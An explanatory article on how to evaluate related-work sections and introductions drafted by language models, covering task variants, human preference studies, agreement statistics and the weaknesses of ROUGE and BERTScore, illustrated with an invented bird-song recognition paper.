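# How to judge related-work sections and paper introductions written by language models

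## What the writing task is and what a good result requires

The related-work section of a research paper describes earlier research and explains how the paper relates to it. *RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 machine-learning papers whose related-work sections averaged 687 words and 25 citations. An introduction describes some of the same research before saying what the authors did. Language models can now draft both, and anyone who builds or uses these systems has to decide whether the drafts are good.

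Hoang and Kan (2010), in *Towards Automated Related Work Summarization*, were the first to propose that a computer might write related-work sections. They described the purpose as putting a scholar's contribution in context, which makes the task different from ordinary summarising. Someone summarising ten news reports of one flood looks for what the reports share. Shah and Barzilay (2021), in *Generating Related Work*, point out that a scientist discussing ten earlier papers mostly wants the differences, such as which paper she relies on, which resembles hers, and which has a weakness that she has fixed.

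Suppose that a team has built a program that recognises birds by their song in noisy city parks. The team trained it on forest recordings with traffic noise mixed in. Theirs is the target paper, the one that needs a related-work section. Five earlier papers, all invented, bear on it:

- Adler built the first neural network that names a bird species from a recording.
- Brandt published a large collection of forest recordings, on which most later systems train.
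- Costa tested such systems in cities and saw accuracy fall from 90% to 60%.
- Dunn filtered traffic noise out of city recordings before recognition. In a test on three common species, this won back half of the lost accuracy.
- Evans, who works on human speech, mixed noise into training recordings so that a recogniser would learn to ignore it.

A short but adequate related-work section might run as follows.

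> Adler built the first neural network that identifies bird species from recordings, and most later systems train on Brandt's forest collection. Costa found that the accuracy of such systems falls from 90% in forests to 60% in cities. Dunn filters out traffic noise before recognition, which recovers half of the lost accuracy for three common species. We leave the recordings unfiltered and instead add noise during training, a technique that Evans developed for speech.

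### How an introduction makes room for a paper

The best-known account of paper introductions is by the linguist John Swales, who described them in 1990 as a sequence of three "moves". Writing teachers still use his model, called Create a Research Space. For example, UMass' handout *Typical Research Genre Structure* gives stock phrases for every move.

The writer first establishes a territory by claiming that the topic matters, stating what people generally accept about it, or reviewing earlier research. In the bird paper, the writer says that park managers increasingly count birds by microphone and that several programs can name a species from its song. Next the writer establishes a niche, usually by indicating a gap (the programs lose a third of their accuracy in cities), but sometimes by disputing an earlier claim, raising a question or continuing a line of work. In the third move, the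 writer occupies the niche by stating the purpose of the new study and often its main findings and the plan of the paper.

In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025) used the three-move model to decide what information a language model needs to write an introduction. They reasoned that the earlier papers supply the territory and the gap, the abstract supplies the contribution, and the title supplies the focus. They checked 20 papers from two conferences by hand and found all three moves in each. The sample is small and narrow, so it is weak evidence about other fields.

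### One name for several jobs

Hoang and Kan split the writing of a related-work section into three steps: finding the relevant documents, picking out what matters in them for the new paper, and writing the summary. They attempted only the last step, working with 20 articles. Their program, ReWoS, received a hand-built tree of the section's topics, copied suitable sentences from the cited papers, and replaced words such as "we" with a citation.

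Neural networks that compose their own sentences became dominant around 2020, but they could read only short inputs. *Related Work and Citation Text Generation* (Li and Ouyang, 2024), a survey of twenty systems, describes how researchers therefore shrank the task to a single citing passage, usually about one paper, with that paper's abstract as the source. Paragraphs with several citations came back in 2021, and by 2024 large language models could take in enough text for the field to return to its 2010 task of writing a whole section. More recent systems divide the labour. In *Assembling the CREW*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a team of language-model agents, each of which chooses at every step whether to read another paper, share its notes, revise the draft or criticise it.

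"Write the related-work section" can describe different tasks, depending partly on who finds the sources. All twenty systems in Li and Ouyang's survey received the list of papers that the human authors had cited, which testers call an oracle setting. Li and Ouyang consider this unrealistic, because reviewers' forms regularly include a question about missing citations. In the bird example, the model would receive the five papers and would not have to find Dunn's itself. Xie and colleagues instead make the system search about 1.09 million papers.

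Systems also differ in how much of each cited paper they are given. Usually they get only the abstract, which is short and free to read even when the paper is not. But Dunn's abstract might mention the recovered accuracy and leave the three species for the results section, and a model given only the abstract could not report the limitation. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, therefore add the introduction of every cited paper. *ScholarStack* (2026) includes a test that supplies the full text of every cited paper and limits the output to 300 to 600 words. Li and Ouyang list three early systems that used no text from the target paper itself, which left them little chance of explaining how it differs from earlier work.

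The output can be one citing sentence, a paragraph, a section, an introduction, or a survey draft, which reviews a whole topic. Survey drafts look like the others but are a separate genre. Their writers typically have to summarise hundreds of studies, according to *SurveyGen* (2025), a dataset of human-written surveys. Survey writers also have no target paper to place among those studies.

| Work | What the system gets of the target paper | Earlier papers | Output |
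|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and Kan | Hand-built topic tree | Supplied, full text | Section of copied sentences |
| Shah and Barzilay | Abstract | Abstracts, from a supplied list or a large archive | Section |
| Garg and colleagues | Title, abstract | Supplied titles, abstracts, author lists | Introduction |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | Title, abstract, introduction | Supplied titles, abstracts, introductions | Section, in several rounds |
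| Dang and colleagues | Title, abstract | Supplied list of candidates | Section |
| Xie and colleagues | Title, abstract, sometimes introduction | Search among 1.09 million | Section |

Doing well at one of these jobs is weak evidence of doing well at another. Shah and Barzilay tested five systems twice, first giving them the papers cited in the published section and then the whole archive of computational-linguistics papers. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows the published section. With the cited papers supplied, one general-purpose summariser came last at 0.14, while another scored 0.30. When the systems had to choose papers from the archive, both summarisers scored 0.24.

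Comparisons across research groups are worse because the data also differ. In *Automatic Related Work Generation*, an earlier review of ten systems, Li and Ouyang (2021) found that every group had built its own dataset, although many had released theirs. They suggest this is probably because different models need different amounts of data in different input formats, which the released datasets could not supply. They also call the 2010 definition of the task loose because it did not fix the section's length or style, or the form of the inputs, so groups could interpret it differently and all be right. Systems that copy sentences got much higher ROUGE scores than systems that write their own. One system scored especially low, which the reviewers attribute to its having to write a whole paragraph when the systems it was compared with wrote a sentence.

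In the 2024 survey, datasets ranged from 10 papers to more than 600,000 citations, and around half of the groups had released neither their models nor their generated texts. There was still no standard benchmark, and *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in research, also lists no universally recognised benchmark for the task.

A citation can run longer than one sentence. Suppose that the bird paper discusses Dunn in two sentences, one on the filter and one on its results. A tester who assumes that every citation is one sentence long hides the first and gives the model the second as surrounding context, so the model reads part of the answer. Li and Ouyang call this information leakage. The answer can also leak through training, because the target paper may have been in the model's training data. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by using papers from 2025, later than the training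 cutoff of the models they tested, but conceded that a cutoff date lowers the risk without removing it. Those papers offer no such protection for a model trained in 2026.

### Four demands on a draft

Readers can judge the text on four qualities in any version of the task. Source support, which many researchers call faithfulness, means that each cited paper supports the statement it is cited for. Coverage means that the text cites and discusses the earlier work that matters for the target paper. Positioning means that the text explains how the target paper builds on, differs from or goes beyond that work. Readability means that the text is coherent and easy to follow.

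A draft can meet any three of the four requirements and fail the other. If the sample section above said that Dunn's filter "restores accuracy in cities", it would still cite all five papers, place the new one and read smoothly, but it would be inaccurate, because Dunn recovered only half the loss, for three species. If the sample left out the sentence on Dunn, along with the "instead" that refers back to it, every remaining statement would be true and the prose would still flow, but the section would omit the closest competing work and make the team appear to offer the first remedy for city noise. A version that kept the first three sentences and ended with a plain summary of Evans's speech work would describe all five papers accurately but lack positioning, because it would not show what the new paper is for. Readability would fail if the same true statements came in a bad order, with Evans's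 technique before the problem it solves and Costa's finding given twice.

These failures differ in who can catch them. Any careful reader will notice the jumbled version, and a reader who knows what the target paper contributes will notice that the positioning is missing. Catching the false claim about Dunn requires opening Dunn's paper. The missing paper is the hardest to catch, because nothing on the page points to it and only someone who knows the field will notice that Dunn is absent. If the tester supplies the list of sources, catching an omission only requires checking which ones the draft left out.

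*Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (Al Sikaiti and Kochmar, 2026) covers only faults that a reader can find in the text alone. It sorts them into four kinds: badly formatted citations, claims about earlier work with no citation, unclear links between cited works, and summaries that never connect to the authors' own argument. It leaves out misrepresented sources, missing papers and biased selection, which require a check against the literature, so a draft with none of the four faults could still be wrong about Dunn.

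### Why there is no single right answer

Another competent author would write the bird section differently. She might open with Costa's finding, mention Adler in half a clause, or cite a different speech paper in place of Evans. Researchers who study literature reviews distinguish a descriptive style, which summarises studies one by one with their methods and results, from an integrative style, which draws ideas together across many studies, and scholars publish both. The team could also compare its work with other studies at the end of each paragraph or only in the last paragraph.

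The version that a paper's own authors published is one acceptable answer among many. Garg and colleagues state that it is "not a unique gold standard". Sometimes it is not a good answer. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar marked 395 faults in 137 introductions and related-work sections by human authors, though they had picked papers whose reviewers had raised relevant complaints, so this rate can't be generalized to all papers.

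Şahinuç and colleagues respond by splitting the criteria into hard and soft constraints. The hard constraints apply to every valid section, which must cite the supplied papers and no invented ones, be faithful to them, and position the new work somewhere in the text. The soft constraints cover length, the space each paper gets and where the comparison appears, and on these they treat the published section as one author's taste. The split seems sensible, though the line between the two is not always clear. Giving Dunn four words and Brandt four sentences falls under the soft constraints, but most reviewers of the bird paper would call it a mistake.

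### Ways of scoring, and measures of agreement

Evaluators score drafts with reference-based measures, LLM judges or human readers. Reference-based measures compute how closely the draft, or its list of citations, matches the published version. They are easy to run and repeatable, but the false sentence about Dunn differs from the true one by only a few words, so a word-overlap score would barely change. Dang and colleagues also use closeness to the human-written section as a training reward, which ties their system to one author's choices. An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Human evaluations usually have three readers rate each of at least 15 texts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, coherence and relevance. Li and Ouyang attribute the small samples to the difficulty of finding people who know the subject and will read several specialised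 papers per text. Some evaluators also check whether each cited work exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

An automatic score is useful only to the extent that it agrees with competent readers, who do not always agree with each other. Researchers test how well a score agrees with readers in validation studies, and mostly report one of three statistics.

The match rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. If the verdict is a choice between two drafts, a judge who picks at random will match the other judge half the time.

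Kappa corrects for that kind of luck. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general form:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Suppose two readers agree on 80 of 100 drafts. If each calls half of the drafts good, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 80% of them good, chance agreement is 68% and kappa drops to about 0.38, even though the readers still agree on 80 drafts.

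Measured agreement between annotators also depends on how it is counted. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar had four people mark faults in ten shared documents. Word-by-word agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for citation format and 0.33 for unclear links between works. A second measure, which gives credit for overlapping passages, reversed the order, with 0.49 for format and 0.69 for links.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the drafts, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If a judge ranks five drafts as an expert does but swaps the top two, rho is 0.9. It ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that rates every draft two points too high can still reach 1. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with domain experts on literature-review drafts and found a rho of about 0.47.

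## What human readers prefer, and how far they agree

Validation studies use human judgement as the standard, so it matters what readers prefer and whether they agree with each other.

### Ratings and comparisons

A tester can ask readers to rate drafts or to compare them. Li and Ouyang note in their survey that many teams add their own scales, such as succinctness or factual correctness, to the usual 1-to-5 ratings of fluency, coherence and relevance. To compare drafts, a reader sees two side by side and says which is better. The comparison is blind if nothing on the screen shows who or what wrote each draft. Careful testers also randomize which side each draft appears on, in case readers favour one side.

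Ratings are hard to pool because readers use rating scales differently. For *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers*, Li and Ouyang (2024) asked 27 researchers each to choose a paper, either their own or one close to their work, whose cited papers they knew well. GPT-4 wrote eight versions of that paper's related-work section from different mixes of inputs, and the researcher rated each version on eight scales. The ratings varied greatly between judges, which Li and Ouyang attribute to writing being personal.

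Since each researcher rated all eight versions, Li and Ouyang could also compare each researcher's own scores, which cancels out differences in harshness. One version was written without the short plan of main ideas that the team had drawn from the published section and supplied for all the others. Thirteen researchers scored that version below the full one, six scored it above, and eight scored them the same. This was the widest split in the experiment, but coin flips would produce one at least as lopsided about one time in six.

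Direct comparisons avoid the problem of scales, but one draft can win even when both are bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore let readers choose the left draft, the right draft, a tie, or both bad. Testers also have to decide whether to include the published version. Şahinuç and colleagues left it out of their expert comparisons, so their experts could say which system wrote better but not how close either came to a human author.

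### Turning votes into a ranking

Ten systems make 45 possible pairings, and readers rarely cover them all evenly. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, copes with this by assigning each system a strength $s$ and assuming that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Suppose readers prefer system A to B in 30 of 40 votes, and B to C in 20 of 30. Then A is three times as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C, so A is six times as strong as C. The model predicts that A would beat C in six votes out of seven, even though nobody has compared the two. Real votes seldom fit together this neatly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

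Elo ratings come from chess and change after every game. The system's expected score and its new rating are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Zhao and colleagues start every system at 1500 and set $K$ to 32. If A wins the first vote against B, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. Now suppose B wins the second vote. A was a slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points and drops to 1498.5, while B climbs to 1501.5. Each has won once, but B is ahead because its win came later. Bradley–Terry strengths do not depend on the order of the votes.

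Both methods rank all the systems on a single scale, so they cannot represent a case where readers prefer A to B for its organisation, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its coverage.

A system's win rate depends on how testers count ties. Suppose readers compare system A with a human author 100 times, and A wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 75%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 60%. A "won or tied" rate gives A 90%, but it also gives the human author 70%. All three conventions are in use, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the number of ties.

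### Two studies with opposite results

Docekal, Fajcik and Smrz (2024), in *OARelatedWork*, picked 40 papers at random and collected three related-work sections for each: the published one, one by GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) and one by PRIMERA (an older summarisation model that the team had trained on the task). Readers compared two sections at a time. They read both sections and the target paper's abstract, checked up to six factual statements from each section against the cited papers, and then said which section was better, or that they had no preference, on relevance, faithfulness, language and overall.

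Readers preferred GPT-4o-mini's writing to that of the published authors, with an overall win rate of 0.80 when ties count as half (95% interval 0.70 to 0.89). Its win rates were 0.79 for relevance, 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.63 for language. On language, readers mostly had no preference, so the win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. If 60 of the 80 votes (two readers for each of 40 papers) were ties and the other 20 went to GPT-4o-mini, the win rate would be 0.625, which rounds to the published 0.63. With the ties dropped, the same votes would give 100%.

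Zhao and colleagues studied survey drafts. They took their topics from a pool of over 3,000 AI surveys with more than 50 citations each, and asked every system simply to conduct a literature review on the topic. Their 105 readers had all written AI papers. Each filled in a questionnaire about research areas, publications and familiar papers, and received only topics from those areas. For each pair of anonymous drafts, readers answered five questions, with written reasons:

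- Which draft covers the relevant literature better?
- Which supports its claims better with the works it cites?
- Which organises earlier research better?
- Which suggests better directions for new research?
- Which would you rather have as a starting point? (Zhao and colleagues call this overall utility.)

A specialist matched to a draft's topic can notice what it leaves out. One such reader marked down the coverage of a draft on the brain's dopamine system, writing that the draft did not explain that the field has no single agreed account of the dopamine circuit.

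The team collected about 3,000 judgements with five answers each. On overall utility, AI drafts won 208 (23%) of the 904 comparisons with human drafts that had a winner. Human drafts ranked first on all five questions. They also ranked first on every question in a smaller biology pilot, with a larger lead on organisation and research directions.

| | Docekal and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
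|---|---|---|
| Text | Related-work section of a few hundred words | Survey draft on a whole topic |
| Readers | Two students | 105 researchers matched to topics |
| What the AI system received | Target paper and selected sentences from the sources | A topic |
| Access to sources | On screen, with statements to check | Readers could look them up |
| Ties | Half a win | Dropped |
| AI win rate against human text | 0.80 | 0.23 |

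The 23% win rate combines results from weak and strong systems. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, has an overall rating of 1449 against 1669 for the human drafts, and on the usual Elo scale that gap predicts a 22% win rate. The other eight systems have much lower ratings. If all nine had been compared with human drafts equally often, the formula would predict a pooled win rate of about 5%. Either the strong systems were compared with human drafts far more often than the weak ones, or the ratings exaggerate the gaps. It is safer to use the ratings only to rank the systems, and the votes to measure the human lead.

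### Why the results might differ

How ties are counted cannot explain the clash. Counting ties as half a win moves a win rate towards 50% but never past it, so Zhao and colleagues' systems would still lose. Model strength cannot explain it either, because GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than GPT-5.2.

Expertise is a more serious candidate. Docekal and colleagues recruited two computer-science students with bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering from their own institution to do the comparisons, and a doctoral candidate settled disputed statements afterwards. The target papers were drawn at random, so the students must often have read about subjects they had never studied. In the bird example, a student could easily prefer a smooth section that gives Brandt's recordings four sentences and Dunn's filter four words. Similarly, in a case study from March 2026, *Writing Literature Reviews with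 AI* compares several reviews of the same material, one of them left almost entirely to the model. That review seemed competent at first sight, but only someone who knew the field would notice its main weakness, which was how generally it treated the readings.

PRIMERA's results also suggest that the students missed many false statements. When Docekal and colleagues had single statements checked, 29% of a random sample from PRIMERA's sections were false, against 4% for the published sections and 3% for GPT-4o-mini. But when the students compared whole sections, they had no clear preference between PRIMERA's and the published ones, either for faithfulness or overall.

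The students may also have judged the human-written sections too harshly. They first marked 41% of the published sections' statements as unverifiable, compared with 27% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for PRIMERA. After the doctoral candidate rechecked the disputed cases, these figures fell to 19%, 14% and 5%. Docekal and colleagues think the evidence the students missed probably affected their votes on whole sections. Of the 23 published statements that remained unverifiable, 6 did so because of errors in converting the papers to text.

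The systems' inputs also differed. GPT-4o-mini and PRIMERA worked from extracts made by a program, which picked the sentences in the cited papers and the target paper that overlapped most with the published section. The extracts therefore reflected what the human author had chosen to say, which is information no real user would have. Docekal and colleagues suspect that this is why PRIMERA did as well as the human authors. It seems less able to explain why GPT-4o-mini clearly beat them, because the extracts can pass on an author's choices but not improve on them.

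*PaperOrchestra* (2026) is evidence against the idea that human authors are better at surveys and language models at short sections. A team of language-model agents wrote papers from an idea summary and experimental results, searching for their own sources, and 11 AI researchers compared the literature review in each with the published one. Across the 40 papers, the agents' review won or tied 43% of the time. The published one therefore won 57% of all comparisons and at least 57% of those that weren't ties. So researchers preferred the human text at section length too, but these agents did not have GPT-4o-mini's extracts, and the study does not isolate the effect of expertise.

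Whether readers opened the sources does not help explain the clash. The students, who preferred the AI text, had the full cited papers on screen and had to check statements before voting. Zhao and colleagues allowed their readers to follow citations, but their records don't show whether anyone did.

Docekal and colleagues also suggest that the students may have liked dense prose. The Flesch reading-ease score falls as words and sentences get longer, and a score below 30 usually means a text is very hard to read. GPT-4o-mini's sections averaged −1, the published ones 24 and PRIMERA's 32. Readers may think difficult writing is authoritative, but three kinds of text are too few to test this, and tastes vary. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), three experienced conference reviewers compared AI-written papers, and some preferred concise papers to detailed ones. Zhao and colleagues warned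 the readers in their study not to be swayed by fluent writing, which may have weakened the effect.

The remaining possible explanations are the readers, the extracts and the damage to the published text, and the two studies cannot separate them. The readers seem the most likely main cause, because readers who missed PRIMERA's false statements could have missed much else. A direct test would be to show Docekal and colleagues' 40 sets of sections to researchers who work on those subjects. The texts already exist, so the test would mainly take the researchers' time. If these researchers still preferred GPT-4o-mini's sections, the students' inexperience could not be the explanation.

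### How far readers agree

Both teams measured how often two of their readers gave the same answer.

| Question | Students (kappa) | Researchers (share of matching answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.51 | 0.861 |
| Faithfulness or claim support | 0.43 | 0.556 |
| Relevance | 0.55 | not asked |
| Language | 0.17 | not asked |
| Literature coverage | not asked | 0.833 |
| Organisation | not asked | 0.639 |
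| Research suggestions | not asked | 0.556 |
| Truth of a single statement | 0.62 | not asked |

The two columns use different scales because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. If two researchers choosing at random would agree half the time, an agreement rate of 0.861 corresponds to a kappa of 0.72, and 0.556 corresponds to 0.11.

The researchers' figures may also be based on very few votes. All five are multiples of 1/36 to three decimal places (0.861 is 31/36 and 0.556 is 20/36), which would be unlikely unless the team compared 36 pairs of answers or a multiple of 36. With 36 pairs, the true agreement on claim support could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. Even so, the gap between claim support and overall utility is probably too large to be due to chance.

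Kappa for language is low because the students nearly always chose "no preference", which raises chance agreement, so the low value does not mean that they disagreed about style.

Zhao and colleagues also found that ranking the systems by organisation gave nearly the same order as ranking them by overall utility (a rank correlation of 0.99), while ranking them by coverage matched less closely (0.90). They conclude that organisation matters more to experts than the number of papers cited. The evidence is weak because there were only ten entries, including the human drafts. A correlation of 0.99 means that one pair of neighbours swapped places, and even the coverage and utility rankings had the same top four.

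### Using readers to check faithfulness

Experts can agree on which draft they would rather start from but disagree on which one supports its claims better, so a preference vote cannot replace checking the sources.

Readers who judge honestly can still disagree, partly because they check different claims. A survey draft may make a hundred claims, and a reader with limited time will look up only a few. Suppose two readers compare drafts of the bird section, and one draft exaggerates Dunn's result. The reader who opens Dunn's paper will vote against that draft, while the reader who opens Costa's will find nothing wrong.

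A tester can remove this cause of disagreement by choosing the statement and giving readers the source. Docekal and colleagues' readers labelled each statement as true, true but with the wrong citation, false, or unverifiable, and reached a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.43 when they judged the faithfulness of whole sections. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the calculation for whole sections gives partial credit when one reader picks a winner and the other has no preference. That should usually raise the whole-section figure, though, so readers probably do agree more on single statements.

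On difficult statements, agreement was about as low as for whole sections. Docekal and colleagues deliberately included statements on which two language models had disagreed, and the kappa for these was 0.44. A single pass also overcounts unsupported claims. For the published sections, the figure fell from 41% to 19% after a second look. The second look had its own weakness, because only one person did it and could see the earlier labels and a model's suggested evidence.

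Specialists can catch some errors from memory. Li and Ouyang's 27 researchers reported between 0.4 and 0.9 wrong statements per draft, depending on the version, and mentioned false statements more often than any other problem. One objected that a draft misdescribed two earlier papers, including where certain language patterns had come from. But specialists can do this only for the few papers they know well, and testers cannot easily tell how many errors a reader missed.

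For *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist made 72 comparisons between survey drafts on 30 topics. They judged each draft's organisation, its analysis and how well the literature supported it. They did not have to verify every technical claim and were not specialists in every topic, so their votes are better evidence about organisation than about accuracy.

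With very little extra work, testers can also find out whether their readers are really checking. *Explaining Relationships Between Scientific Documents* (2020) used sentences that human authors had written about earlier papers. It paired them with the wrong papers to see whether readers would still accept them. For the bird section, a tester could attach the sentence about Dunn's filter to Evans's paper on speech. A reader who marks that as supported has not opened the paper.

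### Cost, sample size and choice of readers

Docekal and colleagues stopped at 40 papers because of the reading involved. Other teams ask less of their readers. Experts in *OpenScholar* (2024) compared model-written answers to scientific questions with human ones and spent about five minutes on each, which is hardly enough time to open several papers. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), 11 doctoral students could each choose a paper whose related-work section they felt able to judge. They named at least six of its references that any good section should include and at least six that it could omit. This method relies on what readers already know and works well for questions about coverage.

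Small samples can reliably detect only strong preferences. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real preference needs about 20 decisive votes if readers truly favour one system 80% of the time, but about 200 if they favour it 60% of the time. Many published comparisons involve preferences closer to 60% but collect far fewer than 200 votes. In *Select, Read, and Write* (2025), five graduate students compared a new system with its strongest rival on 20 papers, and the new system won between 55% and 68% of the votes, depending on the model and the criterion. If every student judged every paper, each figure rests on 100 votes and could be off by nearly ten points either way, so 55% is compatible with no preference. The real uncertainty is larger because five votes on the same paper are not independent. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) had one doctoral researcher and two graduate students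 compare revised papers, using a sample of six.

Teams also tend to recruit colleagues and collaborators as readers. Li and Ouyang asked their colleagues, and the doctoral candidate who settled Docekal and colleagues' disputed statements was a collaborator on the project. Sometimes the researchers do the reading themselves, as the *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* team did for 97 statements that its automatic check had flagged as serious contradictions. People who built a system know which verdict would help it. Even when the labels are hidden, someone who has read hundreds of the system's drafts can probably recognise its style, particularly when the styles differ as much as GPT-4o-mini's and the published authors' did. The readers for *Deep Academic Survey* came from outside the team, its laboratory and its collaborators, which is a better arrangement and need not cost more.

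Votes also go out of date. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and the other systems in these studies already have stronger successors, which might do better against human authors. Zhao and colleagues saved their votes as a fixed dataset for other teams to reuse, but those votes cover only the old systems' drafts. Teams have to find readers again to judge a new system, and that expense is the main reason they turn to automatic scores.

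## Similarity to the published text

A tester who cannot afford to hire readers can compare a draft with the section in the published paper. Most testers use ROUGE, which counts shared words, or BERTScore, which compares words by meaning.

### Counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin designed ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the original formula, which measures recall, the share of the published text's words or pairs that also appear in the draft:

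$$R_N = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(c_{\text{draft}}(g),\,c_{\text{pub}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}c_{\text{pub}}(g)}$$

Here $g$ runs over the words ($N=1$) or pairs ($N=2$) of the published text, and $c$ is how often each occurs. Because of the minimum, a draft does not raise its score by repeating a word more often than the published text does. Precision divides the same matches by the number of words or pairs in the draft, so padding lowers it. Most researchers report $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

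ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the published text.

Suppose the published text is the sentence about Dunn from the sample bird section. One draft paraphrases it faithfully, and another changes two words, which makes it false.

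> Published: Dunn filters out traffic noise before recognition, which recovers half of the lost accuracy for three common species.
>
> Paraphrase: On three familiar birds, Dunn reversed half of the drop by first removing the sound of passing cars.
>
> False: Dunn filters out traffic noise before recognition, which recovers all of the lost accuracy for most common species.

Each sentence has 18 words and 17 pairs, so precision, recall and $F_1$ are equal. The paraphrase shares five words with the published sentence ("Dunn", "half", "of", "the", "three") and two pairs ("half of", "of the"). Four of the five words come in the same order, since "three" appears too early. The false sentence shares 16 words, all in order, and 13 pairs.

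| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| False sentence | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The false sentence scores at least three times as high on every version.

### Comparing words by meaning

"Cars" and "traffic" count as a complete mismatch in ROUGE. BERTScore, published in 2020, addresses this with BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. Tokens with similar uses get similar lists, and the cosine of two lists is close to 1 when they are alike. The program finds the closest published token for every draft token, and the closest draft token for every published one:

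$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf p_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf p_j)$$

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, BERTScore agrees with human judgement better than ROUGE does, particularly on paraphrases. The paraphrase of Dunn's result would therefore score better with BERTScore. The false sentence would probably still score very high, because "all" and "half" play similar roles in a sentence and the other 16 words are identical.

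Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. In *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024), Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues tested ten set-ups whose ROUGE-1 scores ran from 23 to 33 out of 100, while their BERTScores all fell between 82 and 85. Because even unrelated texts get high raw scores, some software rescales the results so that unrelated texts score about zero. Rescaling probably explains why the BERTScores in Docekal and colleagues' results run from −1 to 25, and why *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of peer review, reports only 12 to 18 for reviews that different people wrote of the same paper. A BERTScore is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which scale it is on.

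BERTScore can also miss the end of a long section, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The usual software drops everything after that limit unless the tester splits the text into pieces. SciBERT, the version of BERT trained on scientific papers that Xie and colleagues use to compute BERTScore, has the same limit. In Docekal and colleagues' collection, the test sections average 337 words and mostly fit, but the training sections average 530. Many authors leave the comparison with their own work until the end, so the dropped text may include it. In the bird section, for example, the team describes its own approach only in the last sentence.

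### Why researchers use these scores

Hoang and Kan treated related-work writing as a kind of summarisation, which brought with it ROUGE, the usual score for summaries. *Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs* (Şahinuç, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven earlier studies of citation writing. All eleven used ROUGE, and two used nothing else. *CiteBench* (Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022), which brings four datasets into one format, defines the task as writing a text as close as possible to the original, so a high similarity score counts as success by definition.

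The scores also take little effort to compute and let a team compare its system with older ones. Docekal and colleagues report ROUGE for that reason. But these comparisons can mislead, because scores depend on which ROUGE program is used. When Funkquist and colleagues swapped one program for another, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about three points, mainly because one program reduces words to their stems, so that "filters" matches "filtered". On their five test sets, the best trained model beat the best method that only copies sentences by 2.2 to 3.6 points, so the choice of program can matter about as much as the choice of system.

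ROUGE-L comes in two versions. Docekal and colleagues use one that compares the texts sentence by sentence, so the order of the sentences doesn't matter. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 33 on ROUGE-1 and 30 on ROUGE-L. Agarwal and colleagues reported the same ROUGE-1 for GPT-4 but a ROUGE-L of 16. The two teams used different papers, but the two versions of the score probably account for most of the gap in ROUGE-L.

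### Higher scores for the text that readers liked less

Docekal and colleagues report both automatic scores and reader votes for a set-up in which PRIMERA, an older model, and GPT-4o-mini worked from sentences extracted from the sources. PRIMERA scored higher on every automatic measure, but readers preferred GPT-4o-mini's sections, which had a win rate of 0.83 against PRIMERA's, with ties counted as half.

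| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 42 | 15 | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 6 | 31 | 14 |
| Greedy oracle | 53 | 26 | 49 | 25 |

The greedy oracle, the program that made the extracts, repeatedly adds whichever available sentence most raises ROUGE-2 against the published section. The extracts are therefore strings of copied sentences that were not written to go together. No readers judged them, but it is hard to imagine anyone submitting one. Even so, they outscore every language model in the study by a wide margin. Their ROUGE-1 of 53 is roughly the highest that copying can reach, so a score of 42 is better compared with 53 than with 100.

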